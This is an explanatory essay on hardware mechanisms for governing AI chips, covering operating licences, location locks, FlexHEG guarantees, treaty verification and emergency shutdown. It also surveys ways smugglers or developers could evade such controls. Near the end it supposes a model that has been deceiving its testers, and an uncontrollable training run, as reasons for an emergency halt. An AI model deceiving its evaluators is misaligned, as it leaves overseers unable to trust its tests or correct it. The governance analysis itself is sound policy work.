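In the RAND paper's "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod, with fast links inside it and slow links to anything outside. A university could use one pod for its own research, but it couldn't build a frontier training cluster by buying a hundred. The chips would check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they found any. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets among the ways to make exported chips less useful for unauthorised training.

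Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a pod that can never accept a new chip gradually shrinks. But allowing replacements gives an attacker a way to add chips. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

A more flexible option is an adjustable cap on connections between chips. Each chip would check the identity of every chip it connects to and refuse connections beyond a set number. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, could change the number. If it lowered the cap, the chips would limit or cut existing connections at their next check. A cruder option is to make data centres use slow cables. This needs no new chips, but inspectors would have to keep checking the cables.

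All of these limits depend on large training runs needing fast connections. Suppose two pods each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and train it on different data. After every step they exchange their updates, about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This takes 16 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a regulator caps the link at 1 gigabit per second, it takes 27 minutes, and the pods spend nearly all their time waiting.

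Low-communication training methods make this limit less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 work in which DeepMind researchers trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, at comparable performance. In the example, that would bring the average delay per step back to 16 seconds despite the cap. The regulator could tighten the cap another hundredfold, to 10 megabits per second, but an honest user would then need almost two days just to load the 200-gigabyte model onto a pod.

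Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that governments should use connection limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. FlexHEG could do this by having each guarantee processor attach a receipt to its intermediate results, recording how many operations had gone into them. The next processor would add its own operations to the total, and the hardware would halt the run if the model's total reached the cap. A developer couldn't evade the cap by using slow connections, because the count is passed along with the results. But the receipts depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet, and the simpler cap, which counts each chip's operations separately, fails if a developer splits a run across enough chips.

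Operating licences work better than connection limits against clusters spread across several buildings, because a chip needs a licence wherever it is. The issuer also signs every licence, so it can add up how much computing it has allowed each owner.

### Locks tied to location

A location lock stops or slows a chip outside the area where its owner may use it. One way to build such a lock is to combine licences with location verification. The issuer renews a chip's licence only if the chip's timed replies show that it is close enough to a known server, so a diverted chip stops working when its current licence runs out.

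A chip could also work out its own position and lock itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that would use signals from mobile-phone masts or other emitters in known places. The chips would need an antenna, and the method may be hard to make robust because the owner could block or imitate the signals. The 2025 estimate was that development would take two to four years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that could shut down or alert the authorities if they detected tampering or sustained unexpected motion. The stated aim is only to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips.

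Location locks make measurement errors more harmful. If the issuer lets chips that reply slowly keep working, smugglers can evade the lock by delaying their chips' replies. If it locks those chips, some honest owners will lose the use of theirs because of bad connections.

The FlexHEG proposal also includes a way to lock the trained model. The chip would encrypt the model's weights during training, and only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A developer could train and test the model but couldn't release it without a key from an oversight body. A stolen copy wouldn't run on unapproved chips, but the developer could still misuse the model internally.

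### Failing closed and failing open

A device fails closed if it blocks things when a fault occurs, and fails open if it lets them through. An electric door that unlocks during a power cut fails open, so people can get out, while a bank vault fails closed. For a licensed chip, the most likely fault is that no valid licence arrives, perhaps because the issuer's server is down or someone has cut a cable. A chip that fails closed then stops when its allowance runs out, while one that fails open keeps running.

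Petrie's designs fail closed. A licence that failed open would be almost useless against a smuggler, who could cause the fault by unplugging the network cable. The firmware version also discards the rest of the current licence if two meters on a chip disagree, which may be a sign of tampering. Security blocks could contain detectors for voltage glitches, a common method of attack, and reset their allowance if they detect one. Either response could also stop an honest owner's chip after an ordinary electrical fault.

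A power cut has the same effect because it erases the allowance. Smugglers usually have to unplug a chip to move it, so it arrives needing a new licence. But an honest data centre that loses power also loses its allowances, even if they had weeks left. With embedded off-switches, it can't restart until the issuer has sent new licences for every chip. With the firmware version, an owner who has stored an unused licence may not have to wait for a new one.

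The worst fault would be losing every copy of the issuer's private key in an accident or attack, because nobody could then sign another licence and all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. If someone stole the key instead, they could license chips themselves.

Slowing a chip instead of stopping it does less harm to honest owners. A hospital's AI service might keep running if its chips slowed to 10% of their normal speed when a licence expired. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips would still have the computing power of 1,000, which may be more than a regulator will accept.

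### How long a licence should last

Suppose a company in Malaysia has 10,000 licensed chips, and each licence gives a chip enough allowance to run for 30 days. The company secretly moves the chips to China. An accomplice in Malaysia forwards the chips' random numbers to the issuer and sends back the licences, so the chips keep working. Then an inspector finds the chips missing, and the issuer refuses further renewals. Each chip can still run until its current allowance is used up, which takes between less than a day and 30 days, depending on when it last renewed. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, the chips run for another 15 days on average.

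A 30-day licence lasts long enough for 10,000 H100s to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the company had renewed every licence just before the inspection, it could train a model with that much computation after the issuer stopped renewing them. With one-day licences, it could do only about a thirtieth as much.

Suppose the issuer's servers fail for three days. Honest owners can't renew, and any chip whose allowance runs out stays idle until the servers are back. With 30-day licences, one chip in ten will have stopped by the end of the outage, while with one-day licences all of them will have stopped after the first day. The table assumes that chips run continuously and renew only when their allowance runs out, and that their renewal dates are evenly spread.

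| Length of licence | Longest run after refusal | Average run after refusal | Honest chips idle at the end of a 3-day outage | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 100% | 365 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% | 52 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 10% | 12 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 3% | 4 |

Honest owners can lose more than the table shows. Chips in a big training run usually wait for each other's results at every step, so losing a tenth of them can halt the whole run until engineers rearrange the work.

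Owners could protect themselves from outages by renewing early. If a company always keeps ten days of allowance in reserve, an outage shorter than ten days won't stop its chips. But a smuggler can do the same, and the diverted chips will then run for at least ten days after a refusal. A chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage, because no licence arrives in either case, so each extra day of protection for honest owners also gives diverted chips another day.

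An issuer can ease this trade-off by making outages rarer and shorter. Petrie recommends emergency channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried drives, and licences that last for days, which give engineers time to restore communications. Three regulators could also share the signing. If any two could approve a licence, chips would keep running when one regulator was offline, and a thief would need to steal two keys.

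By hoarding licences, an owner can run a chip for much longer than the issuer intended. In the firmware version, an owner could request six 30-day licences, save them, and run the chip for 180 days after the issuer refuses to grant more. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue new ones. The embedded version makes hoarding harder because each licence works only with a block's current random number.

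Short licences also give the issuer more work. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The issuer would then have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. It could reduce the load by giving long licences to owners it inspects often and keeping short ones for places where diversion is more likely.

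## Where the line between recording and restricting falls

A mechanism enforces a restriction if at least one result of its check changes what the chip itself will do. Otherwise, it only produces evidence. Knowing what it measures is not enough to classify it, because a usage log and an operating licence can use the same meter, but only the licence can stop the chip.

With an evidence-producing mechanism, the chip will do the same work for its owner, at the same speed, after every possible result of the check. If even one result would make the chip do less work or run slower, the mechanism enforces a restriction.

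A meter that always slows the chip by 2% still only produces evidence, because the slowdown is the same whatever the reading. A meter that halts the chip at 10²⁵ operations enforces a restriction, even if no owner ever reaches that limit. Signing reports for a verifier doesn't count as work for the owner.

A location check, which times a chip's replies, produces evidence even when no reply comes. Under Tao Burga's rebuilding.tech proposal, if a chip in Malaysia stopped replying, BIS would receive an alert and could investigate while the chip kept running. If the chip instead shut down after a missed check, the same timing measurement would be part of a restriction.

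### How published schemes draw the line

Most published schemes make a similar division under other names.

| Source | Terms for producing evidence | Terms for restricting |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Verification | Operating licences |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Visibility | Enforcement |
| rebuilding.tech | Effective oversight | Rule enforcement |
| Ansari | Monitoring; verification | Enforcement |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Verifying chip activity; auditing declared training runs | Hardware-level controls; authorization |

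In the CNAS scheme, verification starts when the chip's user makes a claim about what the chip is doing that someone else can check. The operating licence is for cases where this fails, such as when the owner got the chip by breaking an export agreement or refuses a legally required check. CNAS's example design also contains another restriction, a security module that would block any chip without valid, up-to-date firmware, whether or not the chip needed a licence.

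O'Gara and colleagues classify mechanisms more by how they are used than by the device itself, so the same mechanism can count as recording or restricting. A location check can inform a regulator, or it can lock chips in prohibited places. A check on how a cluster is connected can report the number of chips or cap it. This fits the test well, because the class depends on what happens in response to the check.

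Burga's two categories appear as goals in a draft export rule. Under the proposal, a firm in a country such as Malaysia or India could import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without an individual export licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip would need features that let BIS verify its location "AND/OR" features that made it much less useful for prohibited work. It would also have to resist tampering or show signs of it. A chip maker could therefore qualify with features that only produce evidence. Location features would also count sooner, from 60 days after publication, compared with ten months for throttling.

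Koopmanschap and Barten divide mechanisms that produce evidence by when they catch a violation. Verifying chip activity catches a prohibited workload while it is running, and an audit catches a false declaration afterwards. They divide restrictions into fixed limits on a chip and authorization, in which someone approves in advance what the chip may run. A fifth category covers groundwork, such as moving chips into monitored facilities, which neither produces evidence nor enforces restrictions.

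Ansari's three categories fit the test least well. Monitoring detects what people use chips for, verification proves that a claim is true, and enforcement constrains or penalises people who break the rules. Because penalties count, enforcement includes export controls and the power of cloud companies to suspend customers, neither of which changes how a chip behaves.

### A licence filed under verification

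One of Ansari's verification mechanisms, V4 ("Remote attestation via cryptographic licensing"), is a restriction by this test. A small co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that an authority must renew periodically, and the chip slows down or halts if the certificate expires. Ansari describes E4, an enforcement mechanism, in almost the same terms, with the chip slowing or stopping if nobody renews its licence.

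The V4 entry combines two functions that share hardware. The H100's root of trust, secure boot and attestation features can report a chip's state to an outsider without stopping the chip. The expiring certificate would be an addition that uses the same keys and signature checks. Splitting the entry would put attestation under verification and the expiring certificate under enforcement. It would also make clear that Ansari's more favourable readiness rating for V4 applies to building on commercial attestation, not to the expiring certificate.

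Petrie's embedded off-switch appears in all three of Ansari's categories: as a compute meter under monitoring, a licensing circuit under verification and an off-switch under enforcement. Each entry describes a real part of the design, but the design as a whole enforces a restriction because the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

Some writers use "verification" broadly enough to cover V4 as it stands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. A licence can help with that because it makes some violations harder to commit. But on this reading almost any restriction could count as verification, and a buyer could no longer tell from the label whether the chip can stop.

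### Five hard cases

In one kind of location lock, the issuer refuses a licence if a chip fails a location check. The landmark servers used in the check only produce evidence, and the chip would keep running if it didn't also check for a licence internally. The combined system enforces a restriction because a failed location check can stop the chip.

A chip could also check its own location. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a FlexHEG device that times its own messages to a landmark. The device could produce evidence by signing a statement that it is in a permitted area, without revealing even its approximate position. It could also enforce a restriction by entering a restricted mode whenever it couldn't confirm a permitted location. The landmarks' operator could then decide which places counted as permitted, or shut down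 a particular device by ignoring its messages. The researchers suggest making the messages anonymous so that the operator can't single out a device.

Secure boot is a restriction because it prevents a chip from starting if its firmware has an invalid signature. O'Gara and colleagues call it an extreme form of throttling. Attestation depends on secure boot for accurate measurements, so most evidence-producing mechanisms rely on a restriction. This restriction is narrow because it only limits which firmware may run, and an owner with approved firmware can run any workload.

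Restrictions on old firmware can give whoever signs the updates much more control over a chip. With rollback protection alone, a chip that never updates keeps working. CNAS's security module would instead block a chip with outdated firmware until the owner updated it. In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor could stop the chip unless it received an update at set intervals, such as every three months. Firmware that expires after three months is much like a three-month operating licence, because the signer can stop the chips by not signing the next update.

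A mechanism that wipes a chip's keys when someone opens it produces evidence rather than enforcing a restriction, as long as the chip can still compute. In FlexHEG, interference with the enclosure would trigger a circuit that erases all secrets, including the private key. The chip could then no longer sign reports, and the missing signatures would alert the verifier. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional response that does enforce a restriction, by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

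Key-wiping can restrict the chip indirectly. If a model's weights are encrypted for one chip, erasing that chip's key makes the weights unusable on it. If the other chips in a cluster accept data only from chips that can prove their identity, a chip without a key can't join them. Whether wiping keys in response to tampering counts as recording or restricting therefore depends on what else the chip needs its keys for.

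If a usage log shows that a customer has trained a model without the required permission, the cloud company may close the customer's account. Ansari counts this as enforcement, and in the ordinary sense it is. But the chip works as it did before, and the company can rent it to someone else. The log is an evidence-producing mechanism, and the company enforces the rule. The company can enforce it only in its own data centres, so the customer can still go to a company in another country, or buy chips and run them privately.

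The last case is an off-switch that a maker builds into the chip but nobody activates. CNAS suggests something like this in noting that security features in powerful chips "need not be used immediately". While the switch is inactive, no check can stop the chip, so under the test the switch isn't yet a restriction. A buyer needs to know who can activate it. If activation needs the owner's consent, the buyer can treat the chip as unrestricted. If the maker can activate it through a compulsory firmware update, the chip already has a restriction, because it will stop if the owner refuses the update.

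A chip can't easily enforce a promise by its maker that no future update will activate the switch. It would need a permanent layer of firmware that could recognise and reject any update containing a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define a kill switch precisely enough for a program to detect one, and write the permanent layer correctly the first time. They conclude that the best protection for owners would probably be a chip set up for verification, with no forced updates and perhaps with voluntary commitments.

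### FlexHEG, which can do both

With FlexHEG, settings determine whether a chip records activity or restricts it. The guarantee processor handles the AI chip's incoming and outgoing data, can read part of the chip's internal state, and can encrypt and sign outgoing data. One guarantee processor could serve several AI chips in the same sealed enclosure.

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor would ideally be fast enough to run the checks, have a secure source of random numbers, and be protected against attacks that get through the enclosure. Chipmakers could add it to future AI chips as a chiplet (a small separate piece of silicon in the same package) or as part of another component. Petrie and colleagues think early systems might instead use a custom network card to do this job for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in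 place of a high-security enclosure.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a training run stays below 10²⁵ operations. The guarantee processors on all the chips keep a running total, and their settings determine how they use it.

- With a verification setting, they sign a statement that the run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without giving the exact number.
- With a rule, they block the operation that would take the total over the limit.
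- With a licence requirement, they block that operation unless the regulator has approved it.

All three settings use the same count, but only the verification setting leaves the chips' work unchanged. Petrie and colleagues argue more generally that if a device can check a claim by itself, it can probably also enforce a rule about that claim.

Conversely, people can judge some records that a chip can't. A model that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. An investigator could combine a signed record of the work with knowledge of who the user is, but a rule on the chip can use only the computation. Nor can anyone yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to apply the definition automatically. FlexHEG can therefore provide useful evidence on some questions for which nobody can write a workable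 rule.

Researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG relied entirely on restrictions. Each chip would apply a set of rules that several countries had agreed on, and would report nothing. No authority would need to know who owned the chip or where it was. The 2025 design, which Dalrymple co-authored, keeps this as one possible setting but puts much more emphasis on verification. The original plan depended on rules that were difficult to write, and it needed almost flawless hardware and software because nobody would be checking the chips. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require inspectors to know where the chips are.

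Different people could control the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments that must all sign any change. The designers also suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would apply if a licence or the full set of rules expired. It might let small clusters keep running, or allow models that the authorities had already approved. The baseline would still restrict the chip, but the licence issuer couldn't shut it down completely. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, because owners who benefited from a loophole would have no reason to install the correction.

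### What a restriction can prove about the future

A restriction can also serve as evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes enforcement as a way to give guarantees about the future, whereas verification covers what has happened so far.

Suppose that on 1 December a developer's logs show no training run above 10²⁵ operations. The developer could still start one on 2 December, although a long record of compliance may make that less likely. The logs would show the violation only once it was under way. Now suppose the chips have a cap at 10²⁵ operations that the developer can't remove before 1 March. If the cap works, the verifier knows on 1 December that no run on those chips will pass the limit for the next three months.

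The verifier has to be able to confirm that the cap exists, because a secret cap would limit the developer just as much without reassuring anyone. For the restriction to serve as evidence, the chip has to attest to the rule it is applying, when the rule expires and who can change it. The verifier also has to trust that the chip will enforce the rule. The claim about the future therefore depends on an evidence-producing mechanism as well as on the cap.

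Petrie and colleagues call a voluntary restriction of this kind a binding commitment. The owner chooses the rule and how long it lasts, and can't cancel it early. Two rival developers could each make a 90-day commitment and agree to renew it 30 days before it ends. If one didn't renew, the other would have 30 days' warning before its rival could legally and technically start a larger run. Neither would have to give an outside body permanent control over its chips.

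Starting such an arrangement is harder, because each side may want the other to commit first. Chips can't easily carry out a promise of the form "I will commit if you do". The researchers suggest that the two sides take turns binding some of their chips. If each side bound a tenth of its chips per turn, only a tenth of the first side's chips would be at risk of being bound without a matching commitment from the other.

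Restrictions can also provide evidence about chips that nobody can find, which helps with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government might say that it has lost 5,000 chips when it has really moved them to a secret data centre. Logs from its other chips wouldn't show which was true. But if the missing chips needed operating licences, and other governments could confirm that nobody had issued them any since the reported loss, they could conclude that the chips would stop working when their allowances ran out.

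Confirming that no licence exists is harder than confirming that one does. The owner can prove a licence exists by showing it, but a government with its own signing key could issue one in secret. Requiring signatures from several governments would help, because each would know whether it had signed.

These guarantees cover only chips that have the restriction. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could leave an agreement gradually by producing unrestricted ones. Building up a large enough stock would take a while, which would give others some time to react.

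### When a record triggers an automatic penalty

One objection is that the distinction fails if a record automatically triggers a penalty. Suppose a cloud company's software reads signed location records from its chips and suspends a customer's account within a second of a bad result. The chips themselves haven't changed, so by the test they only produce evidence, but the customer has lost the use of them just as if the chips' licences had expired.

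The objection is right for that customer, and anyone assessing how the whole service treats its customers should count the suspension as a restriction. The test applies only to the chip. It is still useful because a penalty outside the chip and a block inside it can differ in who decides, how quickly they take effect and how easily someone can undo them.

The cloud company controls the suspension software, so its staff can reverse a mistake, and a court can order them to. If the rule is in the chip's firmware, neither the company nor the customer can overrule it without help from whoever signs the firmware or the licences. Aarne and Petrie also distinguish between rules that apply equally to every user and powers that let an authority target one user's chips. They argue that with verification alone, users always know what they are reporting and can refuse a demand they think is illegal, though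 they may be penalised for refusing.

Moving enforcement into the chip doesn't always make it faster. A fixed rule in the chip can block an operation before it breaks the limit, whereas a penalty has to wait for a record of the violation. But licences can be slower than automatic penalties, because a chip that is refused a new licence keeps running until its current one is used up, while the cloud company's software can act within a second.

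The cloud company can undo a mistaken suspension by restoring the account. An expired operating licence leaves the chip idle or slow until the issuer signs another, and blown fuses are permanent. Reversibility also affects agreements between governments. If one country breaks an agreement based only on verification, the other can abandon its own commitments at once, because its chips don't restrict it. If the chips enforce the agreement, the second country may need time to get around its own restrictions while the first gains a lead. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, except where even a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage.

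An automatic penalty also works only while the offender depends on the company or government that imposes it. If thieves remove the chips from the data centre, the company's suspension software can no longer affect the chips, but a licence check built into them can still stop them from working.

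## Which governance goals a record can serve and which need a block

Whether a regulator needs a record or a block depends on what could go wrong and how quickly. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, recommends identifying the threat first, then the assurance needed to address it, and then the mechanism.

Suppose smugglers are moving chips from Malaysia to China. A regulator that wants to know within a month that chips have left could use location records. If it wants the chips to stop working once they leave, it needs a block. A regulator that chose a mechanism before identifying the threat might require location checks on every exported chip, then find that it was actually worried about Chinese companies renting chips over the internet. Location checks can't detect this because the chips never move.

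### When a record is enough

A record can stop a violation only if someone reads it, has the authority to act on it, and finishes acting before serious harm occurs. The timing condition is

*D* + *R* < *H*,

where *D* is the time from the start of the violation until someone notices it, *R* is the time needed to investigate and stop it, and *H* is the time from the start until serious harm.

Suppose a regulator checks usage logs once a week and needs 60 days to investigate and get a court order. If a developer begins a prohibited 90-day training run just after a check, the regulator discovers it on day 7 and stops it on day 67, 23 days before it would finish. But if a criminal uses an already trained model to break into a hospital's network in six hours, the next weekly check may come days too late. Checking every minute wouldn't help, because the investigation alone takes far longer than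 the attack.

Checks can also miss a run. With a 60-day investigation, the regulator has to notice the 90-day run by day 30, so weekly checks give it four chances. If each check has an independent 50% chance of exposing the run, the regulator has a 94% chance of noticing in time. At 25% per check, this falls to 68%. If better chips shortened the run to 50 days, the regulator would have to speed up its investigation, because more frequent checks could not make a 60-day investigation finish before the run did.

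*H* is the hardest of the three to estimate. A training run may hurt nobody until someone uses the model, which could be long after day 90. But a developer can save and use a partly trained model on day 60. Once someone has copied the weights elsewhere, shutting down the original chips no longer removes the danger.

Whether a record is enough depends as much on the power to punish violators as on speed. Aarne and Petrie point out that a verification mechanism can't physically prevent a violation, or even force anyone to supply the records. Deterring violations and obtaining records both depend on the threat of outside punishment, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. The people most likely to use AI maliciously are the least likely to give in to such threats.

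A record that comes too late to stop a violation can still deter others, as a tax audit does, if potential violators expect to be caught and care about the penalty.

Some blocks also depend on timing. A fixed cap works even if nobody notices a violation, but an operating licence works only if someone notices the violation and refuses the next renewal.

### Finding diverted chips

Records work well for finding diversion. The exporting government usually has some authority over the original buyer, if only because it can refuse further sales. It also has time to act, since a diverted chip stays useful for years. Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 chips a month and diverts all of them. With weekly location checks and a 60-day investigation, the government would stop the sales on day 67, after three shipments totaling 3,000 chips. If nobody noticed for two years, the buyer could divert 24,000.

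Aarne and Petrie expect this prospect to deter buyers from reselling chips illegally. Records would also help honest buyers. The United States has extended its restrictions to countries it suspects are diversion routes, and companies there could use location reports to show that they still have their chips. O'Gara and colleagues think this could make compliance less burdensome and export controls better targeted.

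Location checks don't show where a missing chip went, so investigators need other sources. Ansari cites research that used customs data to identify hidden supply chains and the countries that chips passed through.

A block adds almost nothing to the search for smuggled chips, because a chip that has shut down sends no signal, just like one that a smuggler has unplugged. A licensed chip has to contact the license issuer regularly, but ordinary attestation gives the regulator the same contact without letting it stop the chip.

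The Chip Security Act relies mostly on evidence. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the security features the bill requires before export may include periodic location checks and software authentication. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Location records can't, because an alert is useful only if the export agency has staff to read it and investigators to follow it up.

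### Making diverted chips useless

Making chips useless once they reach a buyer outside the exporting government's authority requires a block, such as an operating licence or a location lock, because records alone can't stop the buyer from using them.

The issuer still needs evidence to know which licences to refuse. Suppose weekly checks reveal the diversion, each licence lasts 30 days, and the chips stay useful for five years. If the issuer refuses renewal as soon as a check fails, a diverted chip runs for at most 37 days, or 2% of its useful life. If it investigates for 60 days first, the chip runs for at most 97 days, or 5%. With only a record and no expiring licence, the chip could run for all five years.

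Foreign governments don't need to trust this kind of block for it to work. Aarne and Petrie note that a country can put one on its exports unilaterally, although being open about what the mechanism does would probably help sales. This makes export control a more promising first use for blocks than a treaty, where rival states would all have to accept the same design.

Neither kind of mechanism affects chips that lack it, including most of those already smuggled. Neither kind can identify a banned customer who rents chips in a permitted country, so the data centre has to check who its customers are and who owns them, as banks do. If those checks exposed a banned customer, the issuer could refuse licences to the data centre, but that might also cut off every other customer there.

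### Checking reports of large training runs

Here the regulator wants accurate reports, so good evidence achieves most of the goal by itself. The developer usually has offices, staff and income in the regulator's jurisdiction, and a frontier training run lasts long enough to investigate.

There may also be few developers to watch. In the interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A regulator could deal with a group of that size case by case, although the number has probably grown, since training runs of that kind then cost less than $10 million.

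Aarne and Petrie list what signed records could show about a run: the computing and data used, the number of parameters, which safety tests the developer ran and when, and how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) came afterwards. The developer could publish these details, show them only to certain governments, or prove that the run met the rules without revealing any figures. If suitable chips were scarce, the developer could use them only to test the finished model, which would take far fewer chips and still provide much of the reassurance.

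Records might also support conclusions about undeclared runs. If every publicly available model matches a declared run, none of them came from a secret one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this may satisfy some governments, because a company has less reason to pay for a huge training run if it can't release the result. That inference weakens as models become more valuable inside the companies that build them.

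Adding a block only to the data centres that train frontier models seems to have limited value, because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its training run to unrestricted chips. A cap would be more useful against late reporting, since it could hold a run at 10²⁵ operations until the developer filed its report.

Developers can also evade both a log and a cap by splitting a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the legal threshold. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the reporting threshold were just above 10²², none of the jobs would reach it. A log or cap could catch the split only by adding up the jobs across companies.

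A developer can also use distillation. It trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below. If the law applies only to released models, the developer escapes the rule even if the log of the smaller run is accurate. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, so it is also unlikely to reach a threshold set for full training runs.

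### Reassuring rival states under a treaty

The main precedent for relying on evidence is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Ansari, it combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. The agency operates with the consent of the states it inspects and can't remotely disable their facilities. If it finds a violation, other governments have to decide how to respond.

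Ansari compares several AI mechanisms to the IAEA's methods. A chip registry would do the job of nuclear material accounting, and monitoring electricity use would resemble environmental sampling. The comparison is imperfect because border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while a chip looks much like other electronics. A country that steals a model's weights can also copy them without limit, which it can't do with uranium.

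Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assess which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still conclude that this effort would let states verify agreements to regulate computing in data centres, which they can't do today. The proposed scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre inspected by both sides where they could run checks without exposing their secrets.

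Fast detection may be enough to make a treaty stable, even if nothing blocks a violation. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival powers. Each values keeping the treaty at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first to break the treaty would win a race that doesn't, a state gains by breaking it only when

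*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1.

With the example values *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, the expected value of breaking the treaty is 1.35*p*, compared with 1 for keeping it, so a state would need a better than 74% chance of winning for a violation to pay. If records expose the violation early, the rival can quickly resume its own work, *p* stays near 50%, and the expected value of breaking the treaty is only about 0.68. If the violation stays hidden long enough to raise *p* to 90%, that value rises to about 1.2, which is more than the state would get by keeping the treaty.

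The result depends on what the two states want. If each valued winning at 2, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to justify breaking the treaty. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe that destroys both. Counting defeat as less bad could make a race more tempting than it is in the model.

Blocks would protect better than records against the sudden collapse of a treaty. Under a treaty based only on records, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, all of which they could put to prohibited uses at once if the treaty failed. Chips with built-in rules would slow this down, but states might refuse to sign for fear that their own chips would stay restricted after a rival had got around the rules.

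States may also refuse blocks to protect their sovereignty. Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever controls the mechanism would have power over other countries' infrastructure. Requiring several governments to agree before disabling chips might help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Neither approach works well for weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and expect it would still be limited after five years of work. A military won't readily let a rival examine a drone's computer. Even if it did, the rival would need to know that the drone's owner couldn't swap the chip for an unrestricted one in wartime.

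### Whether penalties can come too late

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on an early version of FlexHEG, argues against relying on penalties alone because an AI catastrophe could make any later enforcement "moot". It calls for chips that give every major power high confidence that no other power is technically able to break the rules. A treaty modelled on the IAEA would leave each state able to break the rules and would rely on the other states to respond.

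The memo's argument is strong when *H* is very short. If a state could use a prohibited model to cripple its rival's defences within a day, the rival couldn't rely on a record that arrived the next morning. Limits on training are different because a large run can take months, which gives the other side time to react. Even without imposing a penalty, the other side can take away much of the advantage that the violator hoped to gain by resuming its own training. This is the main reason that Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep a treaty stable. But although this response would restore the balance of power, it would also put both states back in the unsafe race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

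Prevention also demands much more from the hardware. The memo requires that nobody can bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. One of its suggestions is to build in nanothermite, a fine powder that burns hot enough to destroy the chip. FlexHEG's proponents expected to demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks.

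Until such chips exist, states worried about fast harm can at least shorten *R* by agreeing in advance on how each will respond to a particular violation, rather than spending 60 days negotiating after the record arrives. That could bring some training violations within the timing condition, but it wouldn't help with an attack that is over in six hours.

### Halting computation in an emergency

In an emergency, officials might want to stop a model that is attacking computer networks or a training run that its developer can no longer control. They could use a registry and recent usage logs to identify which data centres to call. A cooperative operator could then cut the power within minutes, without any special feature in the chips.

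Records could also help convince other governments that the emergency is real, which a block can't do by itself. Suppose a developer finds that a model has been deceiving the people who test it, and its government urges rivals to pause similar work. The rivals may suspect a trick to slow them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that signed records of the model's training and testing could make the warning credible.

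If the operator refuses to cooperate, or nobody knows where the chips are, officials would need a block. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global "pause button" that combines operating licences with caps on computation and a chip registry. But licences stop chips quickly only if they last a very short time. The table shows how many chips would have stopped six hours after the issuer began refusing all renewals, assuming that renewal times are evenly spread and owners hold no allowance in reserve.

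| Length of licence | Chips stopped after 6 hours | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 25% | 365 |
| 7 days | 4% | 52 |
| 30 days | Under 1% | 12 |

A 30-day licence is a reasonable tool against smuggling but almost useless for stopping chips in an emergency, because they could keep running for up to 30 days. One-hour licences would stop them in time, but any one-hour failure at the issuer would also stop every honest owner's chips.

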